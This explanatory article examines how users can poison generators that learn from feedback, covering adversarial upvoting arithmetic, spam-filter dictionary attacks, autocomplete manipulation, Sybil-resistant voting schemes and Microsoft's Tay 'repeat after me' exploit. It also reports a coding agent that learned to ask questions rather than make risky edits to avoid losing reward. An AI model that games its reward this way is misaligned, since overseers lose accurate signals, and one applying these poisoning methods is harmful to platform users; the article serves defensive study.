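# Poisoning by upvote: how users can corrupt generators that learn from them on social platforms

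## How a generator learns from its users, and where its filters sit

A learning generator produces text or other content and changes its later output in response to users' examples or votes. Some chatbots on social networks have worked this way, as do coding assistants that adjust to the suggestions programmers accept or reject. Users who want to harm such a system or its readers can do so through the same channels as everyone else. Security researchers use the term "poisoning" for corrupting a system by feeding it bad data to learn from. In adversarial upvoting, a form of poisoning, users give positive feedback to bad outputs so that the system learns to produce more of them.

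The attack consists of clicks and messages that look like ordinary use, and it requires no stolen password or flaw in the code. Intent is hard to infer from these actions, since someone who upvotes a tasteless joke may simply like it. The damage depends on what the system's operator records, how quickly those records change the generator, how much one person's feedback counts, and which checks stand between the generator and the public.

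### The loop

Generators that learn from their users all follow roughly the same cycle. The generator produces an output, and users reply to it, vote on it or ignore it. The operator's software stores the output with its context and the users' reactions, and a training procedure uses these records to change the generator slightly before it produces the next output.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has published an unusually concrete account of such a cycle. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company updates its coding agent, Composer, by reinforcement learning (RL), which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. The editor turns users' reactions into signals, and a data pipeline converts billions of tokens (word fragments) of interaction into rewards. The engineers then calculate how to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that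 determine its behaviour. They test the adjusted model and release it if it has not become noticeably worse. Each cycle takes about five hours.

Online learning means updating a system continually as data arrives, while batch learning means collecting data first and updating at intervals. Cursor trains Tab, its code-completion model, in batches short enough to be close to online learning. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Most other providers, they write, train on fixed datasets or on the work of paid labellers, and release a new model every few months. A shorter interval gives the operator less time to search the records for manipulation before it affects anyone, and a two-hour loop lets an attacker find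 out within hours whether the votes are working.

### Learning from examples and learning from votes

A system that learns from examples imitates what users say. The crudest bots just repeat text that people send them. *Ethical bot-making*, an online guide for bot builders, urges them to imagine what a malicious person could make such a bot do. Microsoft's Tay is the best-known bot that users corrupted, and the company withdrew it within a day of its release in 2016.

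Newer methods draw a lesson from users' words without copying them. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the message that a user sends after a reply. They compute how probable each token of the reply was given the conversation so far, then compute it again with the user's next message added to the context. The training signal for a token is the difference between the two:

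log P(token | conversation, next message) − log P(token | conversation)

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, receives "YES, water is wet", and complains. The model assigns the extra words a lower probability once it sees the complaint, so the difference is negative and training makes those words rarer. The complaint works as a vote even though the user never pressed a button. The method can run online, after each message, or on logged conversations. Kleine Buening and colleagues used 14,000 logged conversations. In tests with simulated users, they also showed that the method can keep adapting a model to one user's preferences through conversation alone.

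A system that learns from votes repeats what users liked. Tab is a clear example, because accepting a suggestion is in effect an upvote. In Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing no suggestion earns 0. If a suggestion has probability *p* of acceptance, its expected reward is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), which is positive exactly when *p* exceeds 25%. The model therefore learns to show only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

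The same arithmetic gives the share of automated accounts an attack would need. A bad suggestion that 10% of honest programmers would accept has an expected reward of −0.15, so training suppresses it. If one viewer in six were an automated account that always accepted, the overall acceptance rate would reach 25% and the expected reward would rise to zero. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, and its engineers report no such attack, but any rule that averages over reactions has a similar threshold.

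Meta has built a slower loop that learns from users' heart reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected a million replies by the Meta AI chatbot, each with its conversation and a label recording whether the user had left a heart. They trained a reward model, which scores outputs, to predict which replies would get a heart. They then used its scores to train the chatbot, alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety, and the rate of hearts rose by up to 28% in live tests. A vote also affects how the reward model scores similar replies, whether the feedback is honest or hostile. Han and colleagues describe user feedback as "occasionally adversarial", and they left the adversarial examples in the reward model's training data, relying on the safety score to counteract them.

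If a generator learns by imitating users, an attacker has to supply the bad text, which may be the easiest part of the attack for a moderator to find. An attacker only has to upvote bad text if the generator learns from votes, but the generator must already produce such text now and then.

### Inner filters and output filters

Operators add safeguards to this learning loop. Veale (2024), in *From Guard Rails to Epic Fails*, a study of offensive output from bots and language models, divides these safeguards into inner and outer regulation. An inner filter is built into the generator so that it tends not to produce certain content. An output filter leaves the generator unchanged and checks each output before anyone sees it.

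Developers of a code completion tool can filter out poor suggestions or change the generator so that it doesn't make them. GitHub Copilot used a small separate model that scored each situation on 11 features and suppressed any suggestion scoring below 15%, according to a 2022 analysis that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain cite. The engineers of Cursor, a rival assistant, preferred to change the generator.

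In language models, the main inner filter comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers collect people's judgements of outputs and train the model toward outputs that score well. Veale stresses that this training makes offensive outputs much less likely but leaves the model capable of producing them. If a generator keeps learning from its users, the feedback loop keeps changing the same weights that hold this restraint, so even honest votes can weaken it. Han and colleagues found that their heart-predicting model sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals, because users seldom reward a refusal, and that the scores for hearts and for safety were negatively correlated.

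Bot-makers have long used output filters, most of them word lists. Veale's main example is WordFilter, which the bot-maker Darius Kazemi wrote to keep bots from producing hate speech by accident. It has about seventy entries and rejects any text that contains one of them, even inside a longer word, so it blocks "homology" and "Scunthorpe" along with real abuse. Kazemi deliberately left ordinary vulgarities off the list, so the filter lets through sentences that use them to insult an entire ethnic group.

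Lengthening the list does not fix this. After pranksters tricked its Twitter bot into posting lines from *Mein Kampf*, Coca-Cola ran a 2016 campaign that let customers caption animated images, and it used a very long list of blocked words to filter the captions. The writer Ian Bogost ran an English dictionary through the app and found that it rejected "igloo", "taco" and "capitalism". Few of the blocked words were offensive alone. Someone had evidently tried to block any word that people might combine with others to say something offensive, and a great many ordinary words can be used that way.

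A more serious problem with word lists is that offence often comes from the whole sentence. One of Veale's own bots, which recommended books on Twitter, once said that it had become "as emotional as a woman" only after reading *Hamlet*. No plausible list contains any of those words. Kazemi's bot @twoheadlines swapped names between newspaper headlines, so all its words came from edited journalism, but some of its headlines still read as jokes about transgender people. He dealt with that by forbidding swaps between men's and women's names, a rule that no list of words could have expressed. *Ethical bot-making* calls word lists crude but still recommends them, sensibly, because people more readily forgive a bot that implies something nasty by accident than one that repeats a slur.

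A filter of this kind has a second weakness when it sits behind a learning generator. Users can vote only for outputs that pass the filter, because they never see the ones it blocks. If some of the outputs that pass are offensive in a way the filter cannot recognise, hostile users will vote for them, and the generator will learn to produce more like them. The filter's miss rate before release, even if the operator measured it carefully, stops being a good guide once learning has changed the mix of outputs.

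Checking outputs one at a time also cannot detect a change in their proportions. Without any attack, a quirk in Composer's reward taught the agent to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, for which it might have lost points. Any one question could be reasonable. The engineers noticed only because they were tracking the overall rate of edits, which was falling, and they then changed the reward. Repetition alone can also make outputs offensive. @StealthMountain just found people who had written "sneak peak" and sent them the correct spelling, and its targets called it a "spelling fascist".

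Veale proposes a filter that reasons about meaning and can discuss its verdict. He put several of the bots' tweets to ChatGPT, which identified the stereotype in the *Hamlet* remark and rated another tweet, which had led Twitter to suspend a bot, 6 or 7 out of 10 for offensiveness. A handful of examples cannot establish an error rate, but language models clearly detect innuendo better than lists do. A code word that users agreed on last week is harder to catch, because it may not appear in the filter's training data. One answer is to let the filter learn as well. *LiSA* (2026) describes an output filter with a fixed core and a memory of policies that the operator periodically updates from users' reports, some of them mistaken. This gives the filter its own feedback loop, to which an attacker can send false reports.

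### What an attacker controls and wants

A hostile user has up to four means of attack. Prompts influence the topics of the generator's outputs, and therefore which outputs users vote on. Examples add new wording to the training record. Votes change how likely the generator is to repeat wording it already produces. Fake accounts, which security researchers call Sybils, multiply what one account can do.

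*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, is the current edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Under this taxonomy, a hostile user of a learning generator has query access (they can send inputs and observe results) and some training data control (they can insert or modify part of what the system learns from). The taxonomy also separates control over examples from control over labels, which tell the system what an example is or how good it is. An attack is clean-label poisoning when the attacker supplies examples that somebody else labels, and label flipping when the attacker can change only the labels. Adversarial upvoting is close to label flipping, since the generator writes the text and the attacker supplies a false verdict on it. The taxonomy has no separate entry for the number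 of accounts an attacker runs, though that may be the capability that matters most in a system driven by votes.

Vassilev and colleagues list four aims an attacker may have, and three fit this case well. An availability breakdown makes the system useless to others or so embarrassing that its owner switches it off. An integrity violation makes it produce what the attacker wants said, such as praise for a product or a lie about a person. Misuse enablement removes restrictions so that the system will produce content its owner meant to block. The fourth aim, compromising privacy, has less to do with votes. The aims also differ in how much data the attacker must corrupt. In work on classifiers, flipping labels to ruin a model's overall performance may take a large share of the training data, while changing its answers on a few chosen inputs can take only several samples.

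### Poisoning, jailbreaking and prompt injection

Poisoning, jailbreaking and prompt injection are different attacks, though people often use the words loosely for any trick that makes a chatbot misbehave. Vassilev and colleagues define a poisoning attack as interference with a model during its training stage. In a jailbreak, which happens after training, the user writes a prompt that gets around the restrictions on the model's output without changing the model itself. Prompt injection works because language models receive instructions and data in one stream of text, so untrusted text can override what the application's designer wrote. The attacker may type the text directly or plant it in a web page or document that the system will read later while working for someone else.

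A rough test for telling poisoning from a jailbreak or an injection is to end the conversation, remove any planted text, and see what the next user gets. Unlike the other two, successful poisoning changes the model itself, so it affects people who never saw the attack.

Using a generator that learns from its users also trains it, which blurs the line between attacks on training and attacks during use. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in the real world because it requires some control over the training process. Yet in the real cases they list, the attackers acted after release and relied on the system's continual updates to take in their material. A learning generator gives every user a little of that control, so a single message can both trick the model now and alter it for later. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that the same hostile messages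 succeeded 13 percentage points more often, on average, when the model learned from them than when it did not.

### A small vote count

In a toy example, a bot picks each reply at random, in proportion to its weight. Harmless replies have a combined weight of 98, and a coded insult that the output filter misses has a weight of 2. Each upvote adds 1 to a reply's weight. The insult starts at 2 because an inner filter such as RLHF makes an output rare without removing it. At 0, the insult would never appear, so nobody could upvote it.

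Now 1,000 honest users each upvote a harmless reply, and an attacker's script casts 200 votes for the insult. The weights become 1,098 and 202, so the insult's share is 202/1,300, about 15.5%. That is nearly eight times its share at the start, even though honest votes outnumbered hostile ones five to one. If the operator instead counts only one vote per account and the attacker has 20 accounts, the insult's share is 22/1,120, about 2%.

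In general, with *h* honest votes and *a* hostile ones, the share is (2 + *a*)/(100 + *h* + *a*).

| Honest votes | Hostile votes counted | Share of the insult |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 15.5% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 2.0% |

Counting accounts instead of clicks does not fully defeat the attack, even though the insult ends where it began. Without the attack, honest votes would have pushed the insult down to 0.2%, so twenty accounts were enough to keep it about eleven times as common as it would have been. The output filter does not affect any of these results because it passes the insult every time, whether the rate is 2% or 15.5%.

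The last row of the table supports the case for dilution, the idea that feedback from many honest users outweighs feedback from a few hostile ones. With ten times as many honest votes, the same 200 automated votes have very little effect. But honest users rarely vote. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages receive a heart. At that rate, it takes about ten million replies to collect 10,000 honest votes, whereas a script can vote on every reply it gets. An attacker's share of the votes can therefore be far larger than their share of the users, and the outcome depends on how much influence the operator allows any one party.

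## Spam filters, search suggestions and vote-ranked sites, 2004 to 2018

Long before chatbots learned from their users, operators of spam filters, search engines and news sites had to decide how much influence to give any one party. Attackers tested those limits with junk mail, repeated searches and purchased votes.

### Teaching a spam filter the wrong words

A statistical spam filter learns from mail that someone has already sorted into spam and legitimate mail, which researchers call ham. 150sec, a technology news site, compares the method to a tally sheet. Each word in a spam message gets a mark on the spam side, each word in a ham message gets a mark on the other, and the filter sorts new mail by the marks its words have collected. The programmer Paul Graham trained a prototype on about 4,000 messages of each kind. He reported that it let through fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and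 blocked no legitimate mail. His essay led to SpamBayes, an open-source filter that gives each word *w* a score between 0 and 1:

score(*w*) = (share of spam containing *w*) / (share of spam containing *w* + share of ham containing *w*)

A word found in 4% of spam and 1% of ham scores 0.8. SpamBayes pulls the scores of rarely seen words toward a preset value, because a few sightings are weak evidence. It then combines the scores of up to 150 of the most informative words into one score for the message. With the default settings, it classifies a message scoring 0.15 or below as ham, one scoring above 0.9 as spam, and anything in between as "unsure".

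Researchers in 2004 and 2005 mostly studied spammers who padded their messages with innocent words to get past a filter without changing its word counts. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues described an attack that corrupts those counts in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They assumed that the attacker could get mail into the training set and write the body of each message, and that the filter's owner would label all of it as spam. That label is correct, so this is clean-label poisoning. The attacker fills the messages with ordinary words, which the filter learns to associate with spam.

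Suppose a filter has learned from 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, and the word "chrysanthemum" occurs in five of the ham messages and none of the spam. The word's spam score, before any adjustment for rarity, is 0. An attacker then sends 101 messages that each contain a whole dictionary. The word now occurs in about 2% of spam and 0.1% of ham, and its score rises to 0.95. The attack has less effect on words the filter has seen more often in honest data. The score of a word found in 10 spam and 200 ham messages rises only from 0.05 to 0.35.

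Nelson and colleagues tested this on a public collection of 92,189 emails, mostly from the energy company Enron. They trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and added attack messages containing either an English dictionary of 98,568 words or the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The Usenet list did more harm because it included slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack messages, about 1% of the training mail, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. At that rate, most users would be better off turning the filter off, which would let all the spam through.

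The 1% figure makes the attack look somewhat smaller than it was, because each message was enormous. By the time attack mail made up 2% of the messages, it contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail combined. An operator who counted words instead of messages would have noticed the attack.

Nelson and colleagues also tried a narrower attack, meant for someone like a contractor who wants a rival's bid to land in the spam folder. The attacker guesses words that the bid will contain, such as the rival's name and products, and sends spam full of them. When the attacker sent 300 of these messages to an inbox of 5,000 and guessed 30% of the words, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targeted emails. That percentage is rough because there were only 20 targets, but the attacker did not need to know the message in advance.

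Their main defence was to reject training examples that make the filter worse, a method they called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). The operator trains a small filter on 20 messages, trains another on the same 20 plus the suspect message, and compares their performance on 50 other labelled messages. The operator repeats this with five random samples and discards the suspect message if it does too much harm on average. Every dictionary message reduced the number of correctly recognised ham messages by at least 6.8, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between these values caught all the attack messages and no others. A developer on the SpamBayes mailing list suggested implementing the scheme. Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, replied that he already did something like it by intuition when he trained his filter by hand.

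RONI failed against the narrow attack because a message designed to block one future email has little effect on how the filter classifies the mail the operator already has. The test also needs trustworthy mail to compare against, and it works best when a single example can do visible harm. One message added to a training set of 20 makes up nearly 5% of the total, but one vote among millions has no measurable effect, so a test that examines votes one at a time may miss an attacker who spreads the damage over thousands of them.

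Nelson and colleagues also tried adjusting the score cut-offs for spam and legitimate mail, reasoning that an attack that raises every message's score would still leave the messages in the same order. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but the filter labelled nearly all spam "unsure", even when attack mail made up only 1% of the inbox.

### False reports at Gmail

Spammers also attacked in the other direction, by trying to make a filter accept spam. Elie Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails to Gmail as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The tactic closely resembles adversarial upvoting. Bursztein gives no figure for how much the reports changed the filter's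 decisions, so his account is good evidence that attackers try this at scale but weak evidence of how well it works.

He recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving each further report from the same user less weight, so that a small group cannot supply much of the training data. He also recommends running a retrained filter beside the old one on the same traffic before release to look for unexpected differences, and requiring it to pass a test on a fixed, curated set of attacks and normal messages. This test resembles RONI but evaluates the whole updated model, so it can catch harm that no single example would reveal. It cannot catch harm to kinds of messages missing from the curated set.

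Bursztein blames the widespread use of rate limits on users for much of the black market in accounts and internet addresses, because an attacker who can do little with one account has a reason to buy many. He also warns against automatically punishing people based on user feedback, which attackers can manipulate. In 2017 a group from the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the CNN app's standing in the app stores. Other attackers bought fake likes for innocent people's content, to hide their own purchases or to get those people penalised.

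### Search suggestions

Search autocomplete was an early generator that learned from its users. Search engines choose suggestions mainly by how often and how recently people have searched for a phrase, so each search is in effect an upvote for that phrase. Search marketers believe that the suggestions then influence what people search for next. AlgorithmWatch's *Ten years on, search auto-complete still suggests slander and disinformation* reports that these marketers advise website owners to build a page for every suggestion Google offers.

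The search companies also filtered their suggestions. *Game of Missuggestions* (Wang, Mi and colleagues, 2018) describes Google's policy of blocking suggestions that are offensive, discriminatory or lead to malicious software, and a similar policy at Bing. A filter of that kind would not flag most of the manipulated suggestions the paper reports. For example, people who typed "online backup free download" into Google in May 2017 might see a suggestion that added the word "strongvault". The word is harmless in itself, but it was the name of a backup program that installed adware and hijacked the browser.

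Wang and colleagues had no access to the search engines' logs, so they looked for traces of manipulation in the suggestions. Genuine completions tend to be generic, like "reviews" or "companies", while planted ones tend to name an obscure product that has little to do with the query. The researchers trained one classifier to spot these mismatches and a second to examine the search results for the suspicious phrases. Faking searches is much easier than filling reputable websites with pages about a product, so a planted suggestion often leads to few results. On labelled examples, the system caught about 96% of the manipulated suggestions, and about 96% of the suggestions it flagged were manipulated.

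The researchers then collected 114 million pairs of queries and suggestions over three months in 2017. The system flagged 0.48% of Google's suggestions, 0.37% of Bing's and 0.2% of Yahoo's as manipulated, more than 383,000 in all. Among queries about loans, the rate was 4.13%. Google had banned advertisements for payday loans, but lenders' names still appeared in its suggestions. Manipulated suggestions lasted 34 days on average, compared with 63 for legitimate ones, so any removal by Google was slow.

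These rates are uncertain because Wang and colleagues could not prove that anyone had manipulated a given suggestion. They checked a sample by hand for signs such as an unknown product that appeared only when the searcher added its name. They also started from popular commercial phrases and added gambling and pharmacy terms because manipulators favour them. The rate across all searches could well be lower.

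The researchers got more direct evidence by paying a company that sells placement in search suggestions to promote a phrase. They set up a website to count the visitors. The company's workers, spread across the United States, searched for the phrase on Google, clicked through to the site and then clicked another link there, as an interested customer would. The site recorded 102 different machines in 78 places and an average of 5.4 visits a day. Within a month, after roughly 160 visits, the phrase was first in the list of suggestions. That is very little traffic for Google, but it was apparently enough for a phrase that hardly anyone else was searching for. As with the rare words in SpamBayes, there was little honest data to outweigh the attacker's.

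Other sellers automated the work. A Chinese service, iXiala, gave its customers code that made visitors' browsers submit searches in the background, and Wang and colleagues found about 10,000 websites carrying it. Since the searches came from real people's machines, blocking a few internet addresses would not have stopped them. Companies also tried to push embarrassing suggestions down the list. AlgorithmWatch describes some that offered money for searches on chosen terms to poorly paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

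### Why an early vote counts for more

On sites that rank content by votes, a fake vote can also change how honest people vote. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor measured this in a randomised experiment published in *Science* in 2013. MIT News reported that over five months they manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments on a news site similar to Reddit, where users vote on each other's comments. Because they chose the comments at random, any later difference in votes must come from the changed scores rather than the quality of the comments.

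A single artificial upvote made later users 32% more likely to upvote a comment and raised its final rating by 25% on average, according to the abstract reproduced in The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias*. *Meta*, a forum post about the experiment, quotes a passage in which the effect already appears in the first person to see the comment. Artificial downvotes had no such lasting effect because other users corrected them. This difference helps anyone who wants to promote bad content, but the experiment covered only one site, and how strongly users followed earlier votes varied by topic.

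Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, calls the result path dependence, meaning that the final score depends on the order in which votes arrive as well as on what people think of the comment. In a simple model, two comments start with one vote each, and every later voter chooses between them with probabilities equal to their shares of the votes so far. Each comment's expected final share is half. If an attacker first gives one comment an extra vote, its expected share rises to two-thirds. Later honest votes don't dilute this advantage, however many there are, because honest voters follow the existing shares.

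Real voters follow the crowd much less because they also have opinions of their own, which is why the measured effect was 25% and not far larger. *The difference between a herd and a crowd* recounts similar evidence from Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts's experiments in an artificial music market. They measured a song's quality by its success among listeners who could not see one another's choices. Once listeners could see what was popular, the best songs still rarely failed badly and the worst rarely became big hits, but almost anything could happen to the rest. An attacker would therefore get more from a planted vote on something mediocre than on something everyone dislikes.

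When a site ranks posts by votes, early votes lead to more votes even if nobody looks at the score. Digg, a news site where users voted for stories, moved popular stories to a front page with several million views a day. In the voting records collected by Tran, Min and colleagues in *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (2009), the median story received two votes and the average story that reached the front page received 862. A few dozen votes bought at the right moment could put a story in front of people who would add hundreds of real votes. A generator that learns from votes can have the same problem even when vote counts are hidden, because training on an upvote makes similar outputs more common and gives users more chances to vote for them.

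### Limiting what fake accounts can do

Digg's front page was valuable enough that people sold votes for it. Researchers responded with ways of counting votes that would limit the damage even without identifying the fake accounts. Each design relies on someone whose judgement the system can trust, and suits sites where many people vote on the same item. A chatbot's reply usually has one reader, so there may be no other vote to compare with that reader's unless the operator groups similar replies together.

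Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami introduced the influence limiter in 2007 and explained it the following year in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*. It bases each rater's influence on how much their past ratings helped. The system predicts how much a particular user will like an item and updates the prediction as other people rate it. When that user rates the item, the earlier raters gain credit if they moved the prediction closer to the user's own rating and lose credit if they moved it further away. On the next item, the limiter scales down each rater's influence so that the harm they could do never exceeds their accumulated credit plus a small starting allowance.

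To limit the total damage from *n* fake accounts to *c*, the operator gives each account a starting allowance of *c*/*n*. No account can do more net harm than its allowance, so the *n* accounts together cannot do more than *c*, however they time their ratings. An attacker can do more harm only by first doing an equal amount of good. Unlike arguments based on dilution, this guarantee does not depend on the number of honest raters.

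This protection also limits honest newcomers, because the limiter initially treats them like fake accounts. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*/*c*, the number of fake accounts divided by the damage limit. As a rough illustration, suppose a good rater's influence doubles with every helpful rating. With a damage limit of 10, protection against a thousand fake accounts would delay full influence by about seven helpful ratings, and protection against a million by about seventeen. A regular user could tolerate that delay, but someone who votes twice a year would wait years for full influence. Resnick and Sami also proved that no design can avoid a loss of this order, because a lucky guesser looks just like a knowledgeable rater until there are many ratings to judge by. A system that is safe against an unlimited number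 of fake accounts has to ignore every rater.

The guarantee covers only a rating's immediate effect on the prediction. Resnick and Sami acknowledge that an attacker could use a rating to distort later predictions, but they leave that problem open. It matters because, judging by the herding experiment, most of the harm from a planted upvote may come through honest people who vote afterwards.

SumUp, built by Tran and colleagues, uses trust links between accounts to limit fake votes, because creating a thousand accounts is easy but persuading real people to link to them takes effort. It treats the social network as a set of pipes leading from the voters to a trusted vote collector, and a vote counts only if the pipes on its route have room for it. The collector hands out roughly as many tickets as the votes it expects to gather. Each account that receives tickets keeps one and passes the rest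 outward, and the capacity of a link is one plus the number of tickets passed along it. The tickets run out far from the collector, so each link there can carry only one vote. A thousand fake accounts connected to the honest network by one such link therefore get about one vote in total.

With high probability, the number of fake votes SumUp counts on an item does not exceed the number of links from honest users to the attacker. Tran and colleagues tested this on social networks copied from YouTube and Flickr and on a synthetic one, adding 100 such links each time. SumUp kept fake votes to about one per link while counting more than 90% of honest votes, provided that fewer than 1% of honest users voted on the item. It does much worse if the attacker is next to the collector in the network. In one such test, the attacker cast 800 votes against 400 honest ones. After the collector flagged those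 votes as bad, SumUp reduced the capacity of the links they had come through, and the attacker could cast only 97 on the next item.

Tran and colleagues then applied SumUp to nearly four years of votes on Digg, using the site's founder, Kevin Rose, as the collector. It rejected more than half of the votes for several hundred front-page stories. The researchers examined 30 of these stories and found signs of manipulation in half, most often a large share of voters who had registered on the day the story appeared. On five stories, they found clusters of about 30 linked accounts with similar names, all created that same day. The other 15 stories showed no obvious attack. Careful attackers may have promoted some of them, but others may have attracted voters with few or no links to the rest of the network.

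SumUp can ignore or penalise honest users who have few connections. Only about 15% of Digg's three million users belonged to its well-connected core, though this group cast 88% of the votes. Most of the others had no followers, and SumUp cannot count a vote from an account that nobody follows because the vote has no path to the collector. An honest newcomer's votes can therefore go uncounted for months. Feedback can also hurt honest users, since SumUp penalises every link on the path to a bad voter and may cut off someone who shares part of that path. It restores the links only slowly.

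In *DSybil*, also from 2009, Yu, Shi and colleagues argued that social links could not protect recommendation systems well enough because so few honest people vote on any one item. If each user has ten links and an attacker takes over one account in a thousand, the attacker gains links equal in number to 1% of the user population. On an item that 1% of users vote for, SumUp would then let through about as many fake votes as honest ones. DSybil does not use the social network and, like the influence limiter, learns whom to trust from one user's experience.

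In DSybil, every other account starts with zero trust with that user, whom Yu and colleagues call Alice. Accounts can vote only in favour of an item. If the combined trust of an item's voters reaches a fixed threshold, DSybil may recommend it; if no item qualifies, DSybil picks one at random. Alice then reports whether the item was good. If it was bad, DSybil halves the trust of everyone who voted for it. If it was good and had not reached the threshold, DSybil divides a fixed amount of starting trust among the voters who had none, then doubles the trust of all its voters. If it was good and had already reached the threshold, its voters gain no trust. This rule stops fake accounts from building up trust by voting for items that Alice was going to see anyway.

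The expected number of bad recommendations from DSybil grows at most in proportion to *D* log *M*, where *M* is the largest number of fake accounts that vote on any one item. *D* is the smallest number of honest people with Alice's taste whose votes together cover most of the good items. *D* tends to be small because a few enthusiasts cast a large share of the votes on real sites. Raising *M* from a thousand to ten billion multiplies log *M* by only a little more than three. In simulations based on a year of Digg data, about 12% of DSybil's recommendations were bad when each item had up to ten billion fake voters and an average of 1,239 honest ones. The figure fell to about 4% if Alice had used the system for a month before the attack began.

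DSybil can cope with an endless supply of new accounts over time, but it needs some limit on how many vote for the same item. It is therefore consistent with Resnick and Sami's proof that unlimited fake accounts are unbeatable. To impose that limit, Yu and colleagues suggest making each account's computer solve a one-minute puzzle every week, so that ten billion votes on one item would take about a million hijacked machines. DSybil also works only where an item is simply good or bad, and Alice has to keep reporting which it is.

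New honest voters may wait a long time to gain influence under these rules. They gain trust only by voting for a good item that DSybil happens to show Alice before enough trusted accounts have backed it. Attackers can prolong the wait by also voting for good items. If ten billion untrusted accounts and one honest newcomer have voted for such an item, the newcomer gets about one ten-billionth of the starting trust and needs more than thirty doublings to make up the difference.

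## Tay and other chatbots that learned in public, 2014 to 2021

SumUp and DSybil made newcomers wait before their votes counted for much. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, by contrast, took messages from anyone on Twitter from its first hour, and the company promised that the bot would learn from them. Tay became the standard example of a bot that users poisoned, although there is little evidence that it learned anything from its attackers.

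### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft's research division and its Bing search team built Tay to study "conversational understanding". The bot imitated a 19-year-old American woman. Microsoft aimed it at people aged 18 to 24 on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) quotes the company's pitch: "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets."

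Tay had some safeguards. Microsoft's website, quoted in The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), described the bot's source material as public data that the company had "modeled, cleaned, and filtered". According to BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*, Microsoft employees said Tay had some filters for vulgarity. It also gave safe, prepared answers on certain subjects, including Eric Garner, whom New York police killed in 2014, according to an Ars Technica report cited in Wikipedia's *Tay (bot)* (2020). Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, later wrote that his team had also stress-tested the bot and run user studies with diverse groups. Ingram, however, reported that Microsoft apparently had no automated filter for particular words, including racist labels. Both accounts could be right if the filters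 covered only a few topics and some swearing.

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016. At about 2 pm Eastern time, someone shared the news on /pol/, 4chan's politics board. The thread drew 315 replies, according to Know Your Meme's *Tay AI*, and users posted screenshots of their attempts to make the bot say something vile. Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog whose author went through the 4chan threads that week, puts the first thread at 11:00, which matches if the blog used Pacific time. According to the blog, the board's users goaded Tay more or less at random for nearly six hours and got some laughs but did not corrupt it. Then, at about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered that Tay would repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me", and within five minutes someone had posted instructions on 4chan.

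BuzzFeed News describes one user who tried to draw Tay into an antisemitic remark. Tay replied that it didn't comment on such issues, so the user told it to repeat the remark, and it did. Whatever made Tay avoid the subject in its own replies evidently did not apply to text it repeated. Users also sent pictures of Hitler to abuse a feature that circled a face in a photograph and added a caption.

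By the evening Tay's account had denied the Holocaust, called for genocide, endorsed a conspiracy theory about the attacks of 11 September 2001 and insulted Zoe Quinn, a game developer who was already a target of online harassment. Microsoft took the bot offline shortly after midnight, about 16 hours after launch, by which time it had posted more than 96,000 times. Microsoft spent hours deleting the worst posts. A week later it put Tay back online by accident during testing. The bot posted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck in a loop, telling its own account several times a second to take a rest. Microsoft took it offline again.

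Microsoft's explanation changed over the two days after the launch. On Thursday the company said, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". In another statement that day, quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, it no longer mentioned learning and blamed a coordinated effort by users "to abuse Tay’s commenting skills". On Friday Lee apologised in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), attributing the posts to a coordinated attack on a vulnerability and admitting to a "critical oversight". The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) pointed out that he did not specify what Microsoft had overlooked. The company never published how the attack worked.

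### Did Tay learn, or only repeat?

According to most accounts, Tay learned to be abusive. The Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) says the bot analysed the tweets people sent it and incorporated their language into its own. *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE, classifies the case as data poisoning. It says that Tay used its conversations as training data, that attackers repeatedly used the "repeat after me" command to skew that data toward racist language, and that Tay then began to produce such language unprompted to innocent users.

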